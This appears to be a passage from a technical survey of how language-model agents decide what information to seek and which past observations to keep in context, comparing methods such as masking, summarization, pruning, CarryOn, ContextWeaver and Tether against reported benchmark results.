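Some facts are worth more together than separately. In one example, an agent has to find where the band behind the album *Love Bites* formed. It needs one page that identifies the band as Buzzcocks and another that gives Bolton as the place where Buzzcocks formed. The information gain from both pages together was higher than the sum of their separate gains. A reward based on each page alone would undervalue the first, which doesn't mention the city but contains the band name the agent needs for its next search.

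### Where the probabilities and utilities come from

In the release example, the probabilities and payoffs were given. A working agent has to obtain them, and these systems do so in different ways.

| System | Probabilities | Utilities | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | the model states them | the task sets them | a fixed amount per question |
| REVOIR (Nguyen-Hien and colleagues) | the model scores five guesses about the user's meaning | in the film questions, the model scores an answer against each guess | words beyond a limit the user sets |
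| Ask2Decide (Tang and colleagues) | none, because regret uses the worst case | the planning problem sets them | a limit of 15 messages |
| InfoReasoner (Hu and colleagues) | the model's likelihoods for its sampled answers | the known correct answer | none |

A wrong probability can make an agent skip a check it needs. Suppose the agent put the chance of a changed database at 2% when it was really 20%. It would value the check at 5.2, less than the 10 it would give up to run it, so it would deploy without checking. The true expected result would be 40, compared with 82 for checking first, after subtracting the 10. The agent would have no sign of the mistake until a release failed.

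Dong and colleagues' results seem to contain the opposite kind of error. If the model's probabilities were right, an agent following their rule would do at least as well on average as one that never asked. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, the agent scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. The model was probably overestimating how much it would learn by asking. They found that its stated probabilities matched how often it was right reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnoses, where more was at stake.

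Utilities matter as much. If the reward for a correct diagnosis had been 1 instead of 10, every question in the medical game would have been worth a tenth as much, and the agent would have stopped after the second question with the wrong diagnosis.

A possibility that the model never lists is harder to correct for. If none of REVOIR's five guesses is what the user meant, the calculation leaves out the value of learning the real meaning, and the agent may answer confidently without asking. Because one model supplies the guesses, the simulated replies and the scores, it can also make the same mistake in all three. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a milder mismatch by having the simulated user brush off a fifth of the questions, which REVOIR's model of the user didn't account for. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when the first answer was final. This shows some tolerance for unhelpful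 users, but the test didn't cover cases where the true meaning is missing from the list.

An agent can at least check whether its decision depends on the exact numbers. If checking the database costs 10, checking is the right choice whenever the probability of a change is between about 4% and 75%, so an agent that can't tell 15% from 30% can still decide correctly. If its estimate is near either end of that range, the agent has reason to get a better one, for instance by looking up how often the database changed before past releases.

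## Choosing which past observations to keep in view

An agent that looks up one phone number often gets back a whole address book. The surrounding program adds the address book to the trajectory and, before every later action, must decide whether to include it in the model's input again. The simplest policy is to keep everything, so anyone who wants to cut text first needs evidence that keeping it does harm.

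### Whether old text does harm

Early studies suggested that extra text in the input can make language models less accurate. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the language models of the time got many more of them wrong. The same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used a fact less reliably when it was in the middle of a long input than when it was at the start or end, an effect they called "lost in the middle".

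The evidence on agents is more mixed. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared three policies on the programming tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. One kept the whole trajectory. Another, observation masking, replaced all but the latest ten or so observations with a placeholder. The third had a language model summarize the older steps.

| Model | Whole trajectory | Masking | Summaries |
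|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

The margins of error are three to four points, and the only statistically significant changes were the two losses in the last row. Both methods cut the cost per task by 41% to 57%, except for Qwen3-32B with reasoning. On these tasks, keeping old text added expense but did not clearly harm results, and removing it hurt one model.

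The harm from keeping every observation in view shows more clearly in long conversations. *Organize then Retrieve* (Hsu, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on LongMemEval, which asks questions about chat histories of more than 100,000 tokens. The model scored 20.4% with the whole history and 34.1% with a history truncated to 50,000 tokens. It scored 16.1% with a sliding window of the same limit, so a shorter input helped only if it kept the right part. On LoCoMo, a benchmark with shorter conversations, the model scored 55.9% with the whole history and 32.2% after truncation to 10,000 tokens.

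Hsu and colleagues run each task with the agent's raw history and again with a managed version. If the agent succeeds only with the raw history, the managed version has probably lost something it needed, and if it succeeds only with the managed version, the raw history was probably distracting it. Comparing the results task by task reveals both effects, which an average can hide.

Weaker models seem to gain more from a shorter context. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a summarizing method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of apps such as Venmo and Spotify. The method raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B, a small model, from 25.6% to 33.9%. GPT-4.1's overall rate hardly changed, from 56.0% to 56.5%, but its rate on the hardest tasks fell from 39.7% to 30.2%.

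Most of these models are now more than a year old, but newer ones can still do badly with a full history. In *CarryOn*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on AppWorld. The model completed 43.5% of tasks with its full history and 79.8% with their method of choosing what to keep. On a set of customer-service tasks, it completed 75% either way. Distraction may not explain the whole gap on AppWorld, since the token counts include inputs rejected for exceeding the model's context limit.

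### What each option assumes about relevance

An agent's designers can choose among several policies, and each makes a different assumption about which information is relevant.

| Option | What the model reads | What it treats as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | the whole trajectory | everything |
| Keep the latest | the last few steps | whatever is recent |
| Mask old observations | all reasoning and actions, plus the latest observations | the agent's own conclusions, and whatever is recent |
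| Summarize | a short account of older steps | whatever a model expects to matter later |
| Retrieve by similarity | the steps whose text is closest to the current request | whatever resembles the request |
| Prune against a stated focus | the parts of each new observation that bear on a question | whatever helps answer that question |
| Learn a selector | the stored items with the highest scores | whatever resembles items that later actions used in past tasks |

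Some systems combine several of these assumptions. An influential early example is *Generative Agents* (2023), in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated a small town whose residents were run by a language model. To choose which memories a resident should recall, the program added three scores:

score = recency + importance + similarity

The program ranked each simulated resident's memories by recency, importance and similarity to the current situation. The recency score fell by 0.5% for every simulated hour since the resident had last recalled the memory. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10 when the memory was formed, with brushing one's teeth near the bottom and a breakup near the top. The similarity score was based on comparing the embedding of the memory with that of the current situation. The program scaled each score to between 0 and 1, added them with equal weight,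 and put the highest-ranked memories in the prompt.

This works reasonably well for a character who has to hold a believable conversation. But an agent with a task may need a phone number that it looked up long ago, that nobody would rate as important, and that has little in common with the text on its screen. The number would score low on all three counts even though the next action requires it. The importance score is especially weak here because it doesn't change with the agent's goal.

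### Masking and summarizing

Masking saves so many tokens in programming because observations make up about 84% of an average turn, according to Lindenbauer and colleagues. The model can still see that it opened a file and what it concluded, and it can reopen the file if it needs the contents. Masking suits observations that the agent can repeat. It is riskier for a customer's remark or a web page that has since changed, unless the agent wrote down the important part in its reasoning.

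A masked trajectory still grows because the reasoning and actions accumulate, but summaries can stop the growth. In the same experiments, a summarizer compressed 21 steps at a time and left the latest ten unchanged. Summarizing required extra model calls and never did clearly better than masking. A hybrid of the two methods cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

The summarizer also needs instructions about what to keep. Kang and colleagues derive them from failures:

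1. They run the agent on training tasks with and without summaries, and pick out the tasks it completes only without them.
2. A language model compares the full and summarized contexts of those tasks and describes what the summaries lost. It then uses these comments to rewrite the instructions.
3. The model looks at tasks that the agent completed with summaries, identifies which information it used, and revises the instructions again to make the summaries shorter.

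Like Guo and colleagues' test of individual memories, this method judges relevance by the effect on the agent, but it evaluates a whole summary at once. On AppWorld, GPT-4.1 completed 43.5% of tasks with a general instruction to summarize, 51.2% after the second step and 56.5% after the third. On the office tasks of OfficeBench, the third step lowered the score from 74.7% to 72.6%, while an agent that kept everything scored 76.8%. Kang and colleagues recommend stopping after the second step if a task depends on precise facts.

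Instructions tuned for one model may not suit another. Li, Yang and colleagues tuned the instructions with Claude as the agent, and Claude's AppWorld score rose from 43.5% to 70.2%. But two other models scored lower with the same instructions than with their full histories. Qwen3.8-27B scored 53.0% rather than 65.5%, and Gemma-4-31B scored 48.8% rather than 53.6%.

Summaries are particularly risky for lists and exact values. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to approve every payment request that its user's roommates had made that month, nine of the 47 pending. The summary left out two of the nine identifiers without indicating that any were missing, so the agent approved only seven requests.

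An agent can also mistake finished work described in a summary for current instructions. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduces a notice that Hermes, one of the setups it studies, puts before each summary. The notice tells the model to treat the summary "as background reference, NOT as active instructions" and to respond only to the latest user message. This should stop the agent from repeating finished jobs, but it could also weaken a standing limit like Summer Yue's order not to delete anything without approval, even if the summary preserved her words. Keeping such limits outside the summary, next to the goal, would be safer.

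### Pruning against a stated focus

*SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent filter what it reads according to its current need, whereas a summarizer has to predict what any later step might need. When the agent reads or searches a file, it can attach a question such as "How is authentication handled?" A small model scores every token in the output for relevance to that question. SWE-Pruner then averages the scores over each line and gives the agent only the lines above a threshold. If the agent doesn't attach a question, it gets the full output.

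The small model learned from about 61,000 examples. For each one, a larger model wrote a question about a piece of code and marked the lines needed to answer it. Removing whole lines helps keep the code readable, since deleting individual words can break its syntax.

Reading and searching files used 76% of the tokens in Wang, Shi and colleagues' sample of trajectories, so pruning that output could save many tokens. On SWE-Bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used 23% fewer tokens with pruning and solved 360 of the 500 tasks instead of 353. GLM-4.6 used 38% fewer and solved 283 instead of 277. Differences of six or seven tasks could easily be chance, so the token savings are better supported than the gains in tasks solved. Both models also finished in fewer steps. But when answering questions about a code repository, GLM-4.6 took 29% to 41% more steps with pruning because it tended to explore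 more files before answering.

The agent has to know what it is looking for before it reads. Filtering by a question about the active subgoal can remove something that another subgoal needs. Li, Yang and colleagues give an example from AppWorld, where an agent had to copy yesterday's habit log into a new note and change one entry. SWE-Pruner removed the old note's tags and pinned status from the text the agent read. The agent changed the entry correctly but created the new note without the tags or pinned status, and failed two of the task's nine checks.

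### How CarryOn learns what to keep

CarryOn keeps the agent's progress separate from the evidence it needs to act. Li, Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to pay seven coworkers $20 each. It finds the coworkers' account details at step 9 but doesn't send the payments until step 33, because it first has to check its balance, add a payment card and put money into the account. At that point it needs to know that the payments are still outstanding, and it needs the exact account identifiers.

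*The progress record.* With each action, the model rewrites a note of at most 128 words and punctuation marks. The note's five fields cover what is done, what remains open, what comes next, whether the task requires an answer, and which tools the agent has already looked up. The model is instructed not to copy long identifiers or lists into it. In the payment task, the note records that the agent has found seven coworkers and should send each of them $20. Like a goal tree, the note lists the remaining work, but it doesn't show what each item is for.

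The program stores every observation unchanged, outside the working context. It splits each one into small units, such as single records from a list, so the agent can see one coworker's details again without rereading the whole address book. Each unit comes with a reference to its source and the action that produced it.

A selector, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, takes as input the task, the latest observation and one stored unit. It gives the unit a relevance score r, used for ranking, and a probability p that the next action will use it. The input doesn't include the progress record, so the selector ranks the evidence without access to the next step the agent has just written there.

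*The budget.* The latest step always goes into the working context. After an invalid action or a faulty note, the two latest steps do. The space left for older evidence is

B_old = max(0, B − c(R))

where B is the budget of 16,384 characters and c(R) is the length of the recent steps. If those take 6,384 characters, older evidence gets 10,000. The program goes down the ranking by r, adding each unit that still fits. It then adds any remaining unit with p of at least 0.5, even if that exceeds the budget. In one run, an agent had to text its user's husband, but his contact record no longer fitted. The selector gave the record a p of 0.695, so the program added it anyway, and the agent used the phone number in its next action.

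The program repeats this selection before every action, so evidence can be removed from view and restored later. In the payment task, the agent first saw the details of a Discover card at step 21. They were out of view from step 26 to step 28 and returned at step 29, when the agent used them to add the card.

*The training labels.* The selector learns from successful runs on training tasks. At each point in a run, an earlier step is a positive example if a later action used it. For AppWorld, the researchers check this by tracing which observations supplied the values in the next tool call. A step is also positive if Claude Sonnet 5 cited it when describing, in hindsight, what the agent had established by that point. Everything else is a weak negative example. For a positive step with score r⁺ and a negative one with score r⁻, training reduces

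loss = log(1 + exp(0.2 + r⁻ − r⁺))

The loss is about 0.80 if the two scores are equal and about 0.06 if the positive step scores three points higher, which leaves little to correct. A second loss trains the prediction of the next action in the same way, with a yes-or-no label for whether that action used the step.

Reuse of a value in a later tool call is a good sign that the information was relevant, but it misses some cases. For example, an agent that reads that an account is closed and picks another account has used the information without copying any of it. The hindsight citations can catch cases like this. With a selector that learned only from reused values, the agent completed 73.2% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 79.8% with the full selector. The selector without citations was also trained on single units instead of whole steps, so the missing citations may not account for the entire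 drop.

### What CarryOn gains

The table shows the share of AppWorld's 168 tasks that each model completed. "Five latest steps" and "four most similar steps" are simple policies that Li, Yang and colleagues included for comparison. The similarity policy also kept the latest step.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 43.5% | 65.5% | 53.6% |
| Five latest steps | 42.9% | 53.6% | 48.8% |
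| Four most similar steps | 11.9% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| ACON | 70.2% | 53.0% | 48.8% |
| SWE-Pruner | 79.2% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| CarryOn | 79.8% | 84.5% | 72.0% |

With Claude, CarryOn completed 134 tasks and SWE-Pruner completed 133, but each method ran only once. SWE-Pruner passed 993 of the 1,077 individual checks that make up the tasks, while CarryOn passed 962. CarryOn's lead is much more convincing with Qwen, where it completed 27 more tasks than SWE-Pruner.

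When the researchers removed the progress record, Claude's score fell from 79.8% to 66.1%. When they kept the record but replaced the selector with a rule that filled the budget with the most recent units, the score fell only to 76.2%, a difference of six tasks. The record, a short note of what was done and what was left, therefore contributed more than the trained selector's choice of evidence. Raising the record's length limit above 128 didn't help. Claude completed 130 tasks with a limit of 64, 134 with 128 and 131 with 256. These tests cover only Claude on AppWorld. SWE-Pruner ran without such a record, so it might benefit from one too.

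Results on the customer-service tasks in the Tau2 Telecom benchmark also suggest that the progress record matters most. In 107 of CarryOn's 120 runs on these tasks, the whole history fitted within the budget, so the selector had nothing to choose. The selector made no choices in any of Gemma's 40 runs, yet Gemma completed 31 tasks with CarryOn and 25 with its full history. That gain must come from the progress record, the instructions that accompany it, or chance.

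CarryOn doesn't always outperform the alternatives. On Tau2, Claude completed 30 of the 40 tasks with CarryOn, the same number as with the full history but two fewer than with LLMLingua-2, which shortens text without regard to the task. On OfficeBench, Qwen scored 66.3% with both CarryOn and the full history, though CarryOn used about a third of the tokens.

CarryOn also did no better than the other methods on AppWorld's 63 hard tasks. Claude completed 41 of them with CarryOn and 46 with SWE-Pruner. Qwen completed 39 with CarryOn and 42 with the full history, and Gemma completed 39 with either CarryOn or SWE-Pruner. Most of CarryOn's advantage came from the easy and medium tasks, even though a method for managing long trajectories should help most on hard tasks, which tend to take more steps.

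Of the older evidence the selector chose, 30.7% on AppWorld and 31.2% on OfficeBench was at least ten steps old. The share was 48.8% on Tau2, but from only 13 runs. The agent may not have needed everything the selector chose, and the strong result for recent units suggests that many tasks could be completed without the older ones.

### Relevant text that doesn't resemble the request

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Escaping the Context Bottleneck* that retrieval by similarity does badly because long tasks depend on "reasoning anchors", pieces of information that later steps require but whose text may have little in common with the current request. For example, a coordinate on a map page can look unimportant when the agent first sees it but later determine the answer.

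ActiveContext uses a small model to rewrite the agent's working memory after every step. A larger model, left unchanged, acts on that memory and the latest observation. The small model is trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only when the larger model completes the task. Nobody has to label the relevant text, but when a task fails, the reward doesn't indicate which omission caused the failure.

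With Gemini 3.0 Flash as the larger model, ActiveContext completed 41.2% of the web tasks in WebArena, compared with 36.4% for an agent with its full context, a difference of about eight tasks out of 165. The full-context agent already had placeholders in place of old web pages, so this is a gain over masking. On DeepSearch, a set of questions that require several searches, ActiveContext scored 57.1% with 6,600 tokens per task, and the full-context agent scored 53.9% with 46,700.

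Relevant text can differ from the request, as in the case of the nut allergy and the macarons, but this may not be why similarity does so badly for agents. Three groups have compared keeping the most similar material with keeping the most recent.

| Test | Most recent | Most similar |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Claude Sonnet 5 (Li, Yang and colleagues) | 42.9% | 11.9% |
| AppWorld, GPT-4.1 (Kang and colleagues) | 45.8% | 27.4% |
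| ALFWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Hsu and colleagues) | 70.1% | 42.5% |
| Eight-question search, GPT-4.1 (Kang and colleagues) | 29.3% | 33.1% |
| LoCoMo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Hsu and colleagues) | 31.4% | 34.8% |
| LongMemEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Hsu and colleagues) | 16.1% | 23.2% |

Keeping recent observations worked better when the agent had to carry out a task, and retrieving similar ones worked better when it had to answer questions. A likely reason for the first result is that agents lose track of their progress when they see a few similar steps from different points in the task. With similarity retrieval, Claude made 7,284 model calls on AppWorld, compared with 2,727 with its full history, which suggests it kept repeating work. Missing anchors can't be the main reason, because a window of recent steps doesn't contain old anchors either. In question answering, there is less progress to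 lose track of, and the question often shares words with the passage that answers it.

The results for ActiveContext only weakly support its explanation. Li, Lyu and colleagues point to WebArena's 30 map tasks, where Gemini 3.0 Flash completed 33.3% with ActiveContext and 6.7% without any memory. But with Synapse, which retrieves a successful past run as an example, it completed 26.7%, only two fewer tasks than with ActiveContext. Synapse also beat ActiveContext on DeepSearch with both GPT-4o (39.1% to 34.7%) and GPT-4o mini (41.0% to 34.9%). These results don't refute the idea of anchors, because a worked example can help without containing the missing fact, but they show that retrieval by similarity can be useful when it finds a method to imitate.

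The DeepSearch results also seem to contain a copying error. The full-context success rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o are identical on all seven datasets, so the reported gain for at least one of those models is unreliable.

A fairer test would hold the progress record and the recent steps fixed and change only how the agent ranks older evidence. CarryOn tested ranking by recency this way, but not ranking by similarity. Guo and colleagues found almost no correlation between a memory's similarity and its measured worth, which is better evidence for the claim about anchors than any of these success rates.

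### When each option makes sense

Keeping every observation is reasonable while the trajectory is short or the task depends on many exact details, because it avoids the risk of deleting something the agent needs. Even carefully tuned summaries carry that risk, as GPT-4.1's losses on hard AppWorld tasks show.

Keeping only the latest steps, called a sliding window, takes little computation and works if each action depends mainly on what just happened. Raising the token limit slightly can help more than using a more sophisticated method. In Hsu and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, raising the limit from 1,950 to 2,200 tokens increased the sliding window's score from 29.1% to 70.1%. Their own system, which files notes in folders and has a model search them, rose from 56.7% to 73.9%, so its advantage shrank from 27.6 points to 3.8.

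Masking is probably the best default for programming agents because it needs no extra model, and the agent can reopen a file if it masked too much. Summaries are more useful when even the list of past actions is too long, provided the agent keeps exact values somewhere else. Similarity retrieval works well for questions about a stored conversation or document, but an agent that also has to act needs a separate record of its progress.

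Pruning a tool's output against a question works best when the output is long and the agent needs only one part of it. An agent that is exploring, or that has to copy something in full, should read the whole output. The program can also save the original to a file so the agent can return to it.

A learned selector needs successful runs of similar tasks to train on, and CarryOn used a separate selector for each benchmark. But selectors can sometimes transfer to different tasks. Hsu and colleagues trained a small retrieval model only on conversations from LoCoMo, and it raised their system's ALFWorld score from 40.3% to 64.9%. They rewarded the model during training for finding the passages that LoCoMo marks as evidence, so this approach requires someone to label the evidence in the training data.

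Agents can combine these options, and CarryOn's results suggest an order for adding them. The progress record takes up little space and requires no training, so it is a sensible first addition alongside the exact goal and the latest observations. Everything older can stay in an archive outside the working context. A selector is worth training if it beats filling the remaining space with recent material, as it did on AppWorld by six tasks out of 168.

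## Recording which earlier steps a later step depends on

A selector has to judge from the text of an old observation whether the agent will need it again. An agent can avoid some of that guesswork by recording, as it works, which earlier steps each step depends on. Suppose a programming agent sees an error message at step 5, opens the file responsible at step 12 and edits it at step 40. If the agent stores a link from step 40 to step 12 and another from step 12 to step 5, it can later trace the edit back to the error message, even if the two texts have little in common. Such links form a dependency graph.

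A goal tree links a step to the goal it serves, while a dependency graph links it to the earlier information the agent relied on. In a plan for a workshop, the goal tree places ordering lunch under the workshop. The dependency graph links the lunch order to the venue's rule on outside caterers, because the agent relied on that rule when it chose a caterer. The agent can follow links backward from its current step to find observations worth keeping in view, and forward from a changed fact to find conclusions that may no longer hold.

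Programs tracked outdated conclusions this way long before language models. In *PACMI*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to truth maintenance systems, such as the one Jon Doyle described in 1979. Doyle's program stored a justification with each belief and, when a justification failed, reconsidered the beliefs that depended on it. In 1986 Johan de Kleer described a version that recorded the sets of assumptions under which each belief held, so a program could consider several possibilities at once. Tracking dependencies is harder for a language-model agent, because its observations are mostly in ordinary language and it has to work out how they relate before it can store a link.

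### How ContextWeaver chooses what to keep

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextWeaver*, use a dependency graph to decide which old observations a programming agent sees in full. After each step, their program does the following:

1. It makes a node for the step. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, summarizes the agent's reasoning, action and observation, and the program adds any test results.
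2. It chooses the node's parents, which are the earlier steps that the new step relies on. A step whose tests failed can't become a parent, and neither can one that a later fix has replaced.
3. It collects ancestors. It takes the parents first, then the parents' parents, and so on level by level (a breadth-first search), until it has five steps or runs out.
4. It builds the working context. The current step and the collected ancestors stay in full. For every other step, the program keeps the reasoning and the action but replaces the observation with a summary of at most 300 characters.

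The two steps just before the current one always take two of the five places, so the graph decides only the other three.

In the full version, a language model chooses one to three parents from the 50 most recent eligible steps. Most of the experiments used a cheaper version that scores each earlier step with a formula:

score = 3 × (shared files) + √(shared identifiers) + 0.5 × recency

Identifiers are names in the code, such as function names, and recency runs from 0 for the oldest candidate to 1 for the newest. If the oldest candidate shared two files and nine identifiers with the current step, it would score 6 + 3 + 0 = 9. If the newest shared one file and four identifiers, it would score 3 + 2 + 0.5 = 5.5. The five highest-scoring steps become parents, as long as each shares a file or at least three identifiers with the current step.

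Because there can be up to five parents for three places, the version that uses fewer resources will often fill up before it reaches any grandparents. It then works more like ranking earlier steps by what they share with the current one than searching a graph.

### Whether the graph makes the difference

Wu and colleagues mainly compared ContextWeaver with a sliding window of the latest six observations. On 186 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 66.5% with the sliding window and 72.6% with ContextWeaver, averaged over three runs. With ContextWeaver, the agent also took 46 steps per task instead of 56 and repeated read commands half as many times. More than half of the observations the graph kept were over six steps old, so the sliding window would have dropped them.

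In one task, an agent built on the open model GLM-5 had to change a file called vendors.py. With the sliding window, it spent 32 of its 88 steps repeating the same four searches and ran out of money without editing anything. With ContextWeaver, it read the relevant parts of the file between steps 31 and 50 and still had them in full when it made the edit at step 76.

The improvement was smaller on some other benchmarks. It was 1.6 points on terminal tasks, and there was no improvement on the 28 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro's hardest set that the researchers could grade.

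ContextWeaver's summaries add to the cost, so Wu and colleagues also tested a sliding window with the same total budget. With the open model Kimi-K2.5, they raised its limit from $0.60 to $1.08 per task to cover the average cost of the summaries. The sliding window scored 54.1% with the lower limit and 53.4% with the higher one, while ContextWeaver scored 62.7%. Although the budgets were equal, the sliding window used only $0.65 per task on average and ContextWeaver used $0.91. But since the higher limit didn't improve its score, the sliding window was probably held back by missing the right information rather than by its budget.

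None of this shows that the links matter, because ContextWeaver's agent also gets summaries that the sliding-window agent doesn't get. Wu and colleagues ran a better test, which kept the rest of ContextWeaver fixed and changed only how it picks the three older observations. They used 42 tasks from SWE-EVO, where an agent must implement a whole software release from its release notes, and 47 tasks from a multilingual programming benchmark. The table also includes two separate methods, the sliding window and BM25 keyword retrieval. BM25 also keeps six observations, and picks three of them by how well their words match the current step.

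| How the agent's older observations are chosen | SWE-EVO | Multilingual sample |
|---|---|---|
| ContextWeaver, by the graph | 31.7% | 46.8% |
| ContextWeaver, most recent | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| ContextWeaver, at random | 22.2% | 43.3% |
| Keyword retrieval | 32.5% | 37.6% |
| Sliding window | 23.8% | 40.4% |

On SWE-EVO, the agent solved about 13 tasks per run when the graph selected which earlier steps it saw, compared with 8 when it saw the most recent steps and 9 when it saw random ones. The difference seems too large to be chance, so it matters which old observations the agent sees. But keyword retrieval did just as well without a graph, and apparently without the summaries.

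Retrieval did worse than the graph on the multilingual sample and somewhat worse on SWE-Bench Pro's Python tasks (69.4% vs. 72.6%), but slightly better on terminal tasks. None of these differences was statistically significant. Retrieval by similarity had done badly on AppWorld, probably because agents lost track of their progress. In these tests, the agent always had its latest observations and a record of its own actions, so matching words was a reasonable way to choose what else to include.

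The two versions of ContextWeaver also scored almost the same. With Kimi-K2.5, the formula version scored 62.7% and the language model version 63.3%. With Claude, they scored 72.6% and 72.9%. If the benefit came from identifying real logical dependencies, a model that reasons about them should do better than a count of shared files and names. The model may have judged the dependencies badly, or the formula may be enough for code, where a step that depends on another usually mentions the same file or function.

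Together, the retrieval result and the tie are good evidence for choosing old observations by their connection to the current step instead of by recency, but they give little support to the stronger claim that an agent has to store a dependency structure. The graph should help most when a step depends on an earlier step that shares no words with it, and programming tasks probably contain few such cases.

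Keeping the most recent steps sometimes works better than tracking dependencies. In one task, the agent had to move a message handler from one file to another. It failed in all three runs with ContextWeaver and succeeded in two with the sliding window. In one of the failed runs, the agent replaced an import that the rest of the file still needed. Wu and colleagues conclude that the latest full view of that file mattered more here than older dependencies.

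### Links from reused text, and links written in advance

A program can also find links by watching what the agent copies. Kashmira, Dantanarayana and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRender*, link each reuse of a distinctive value, such as a customer number, to the first tool result that contained it. A tool result's reuse score is

c = Σ 1/n

with one term for each reuse, where n is the number of tool results that contain the value. A value that appears everywhere therefore counts for little. The program combines the reuse score with recency and similarity, and uses the total to fill a budget of 6,000 tokens.

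In one AppWorld task, an agent had to settle a dinner bill among roommates. It looked up their contact details at turn 8, used two of the email addresses at turns 15 and 16, and needed a third, Nancy's, at turn 18. By then, selecting by recency or similarity would have dropped the contact list. Selecting by reuse can keep the list, but only indirectly. The agent hadn't used Nancy's address yet, so no link led to it. A match on another roommate's username raised the score of the whole list, which included her address. As Kashmira and colleagues acknowledge, the score is a rough predictor of what the agent will need and doesn't establish a dependency.

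With GPT-4.1, adding a reuse score to recency and similarity raised the share of completed AppWorld tasks from 72.6% to 75.6%, a gain of five tasks out of 168. Of the tool results that the agent reused more than 25 turns later, the program kept 68.5% in view with the reuse score and 22.7% without it. This measure favors the method because it counts a result as needed when a later step repeats one of its identifiers, which is almost the same signal the score uses.

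In *Dep-Search* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model writes down the dependencies before it starts searching. It splits a question into sub-questions and marks which ones need another's answer. To find out when a film's director was born, for example, it first has to find out who directed the film. These links help set the order of work, but to recall what it has learned, the system retrieves its newest notes and those most similar to the current query rather than following the links.

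With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, Dep-Search averaged 39.3 points across seven question-answering datasets. The average fell to 36.0 when questions weren't split into sub-questions, and to 34.0 without the memory. Removing the sub-questions also removes the links between them, so this test can't show how much the links alone contribute.

### Finding conclusions that are out of date

An agent can also store a correct conclusion that later becomes wrong. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, study an assistant that publishes software and remembers which objects have passed a verification check, to avoid repeating the check. In one simulated history, a library called grouse uses a model called aspen, which is signed with a key called onyx. All three pass the assistant's check in session 1. In session 23 the user mentions a security notice that revokes the key,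 and in session 29 asks the assistant to publish grouse.

An object passes only if it has no fault of its own and everything it rests on passes:

pass(v) = own(v) ∧ pass(u₁) ∧ pass(u₂) ∧ …

Here own(v) is true if object v hasn't itself failed, and u₁, u₂ and so on are the objects v depends on. When the key fails, so do the model and the library. But the assistant's memory still contains a separate record that grouse passed. The notice mentions only the key and the request mentions only the library, so nothing connects the two. In the experiment, the assistant published grouse without checking it.

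A more capable model couldn't have avoided this by reading the same records more carefully, because the retrieval system can return the same records about grouse whether or not the store contains the notice about the key. The assistant then has no basis for deciding differently in the two cases. It could repeat the check, but the point of storing the result was to avoid that.

Even when the notice was in view, the assistant often missed the connection. When it relied on an outdated pass without checking, it published 645 of 657 objects if its context window contained nothing about the failed object they depended on, and 199 of 318 if the window contained something about it. The assistant had to reconstruct the chain of dependencies from whichever pieces retrieval had returned.

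Wang, Wu and colleagues' system, Tether, adds a field to each stored verdict that lists the exact versions the verdict rests on. A model fills in this field when it records the verdict, which is easiest then because the build log containing the relations is often in the same session. Before the assistant reads a passing verdict, the program follows the links through the whole store. If it reaches an object that has failed, has an unknown status, or has a newer version on record, it shows the verdict as unsettled. The assistant doesn't see the links, but it sees that it has no valid pass for grouse, so it checks again.

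The researchers tested this on FALLOUT, a benchmark they generated with 60 simulated histories and 2,903 publishing decisions. In 1,364 of those decisions, the object failed because of something it depended on. The table shows results with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, including how many of these objects the assistant published and how often it ran a check.

| Memory | Affected objects published | Checks per object (all objects) |
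|---|---|---|
| None, so the assistant checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Separate facts, with every earlier pass cancelled after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Mem0, A-Mem and Graphiti are existing memory systems. A-Mem links notes on related subjects, and Graphiti cancels a fact when a newer one contradicts it. Neither handles this case well, since a revoked key doesn't contradict a statement about a library. The assistant was fairly safe with these two systems mainly because it rechecked most objects anyway. Cancelling every earlier pass after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed about a third more checks, because most of the cancelled passes were still valid.

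Giving the assistant more text didn't solve the problem either. When both the assistant and the model writing its memory could see the whole store of separate facts, the assistant still published 25% of affected objects.

A dependency graph can also record what kind of support each link represents. In an example from Wang, Liu and colleagues, an agent learns that the hotel it planned to use is sold out. Their system, PACMI, marks the old availability record as superseded. A claim that rested on that record needs checking again, and a decision that used the claim becomes part of the history. A record that only resembles the outdated one stays active because no link connects them. PACMI keeps all the original text, so the agent can still answer questions about its earlier plan.

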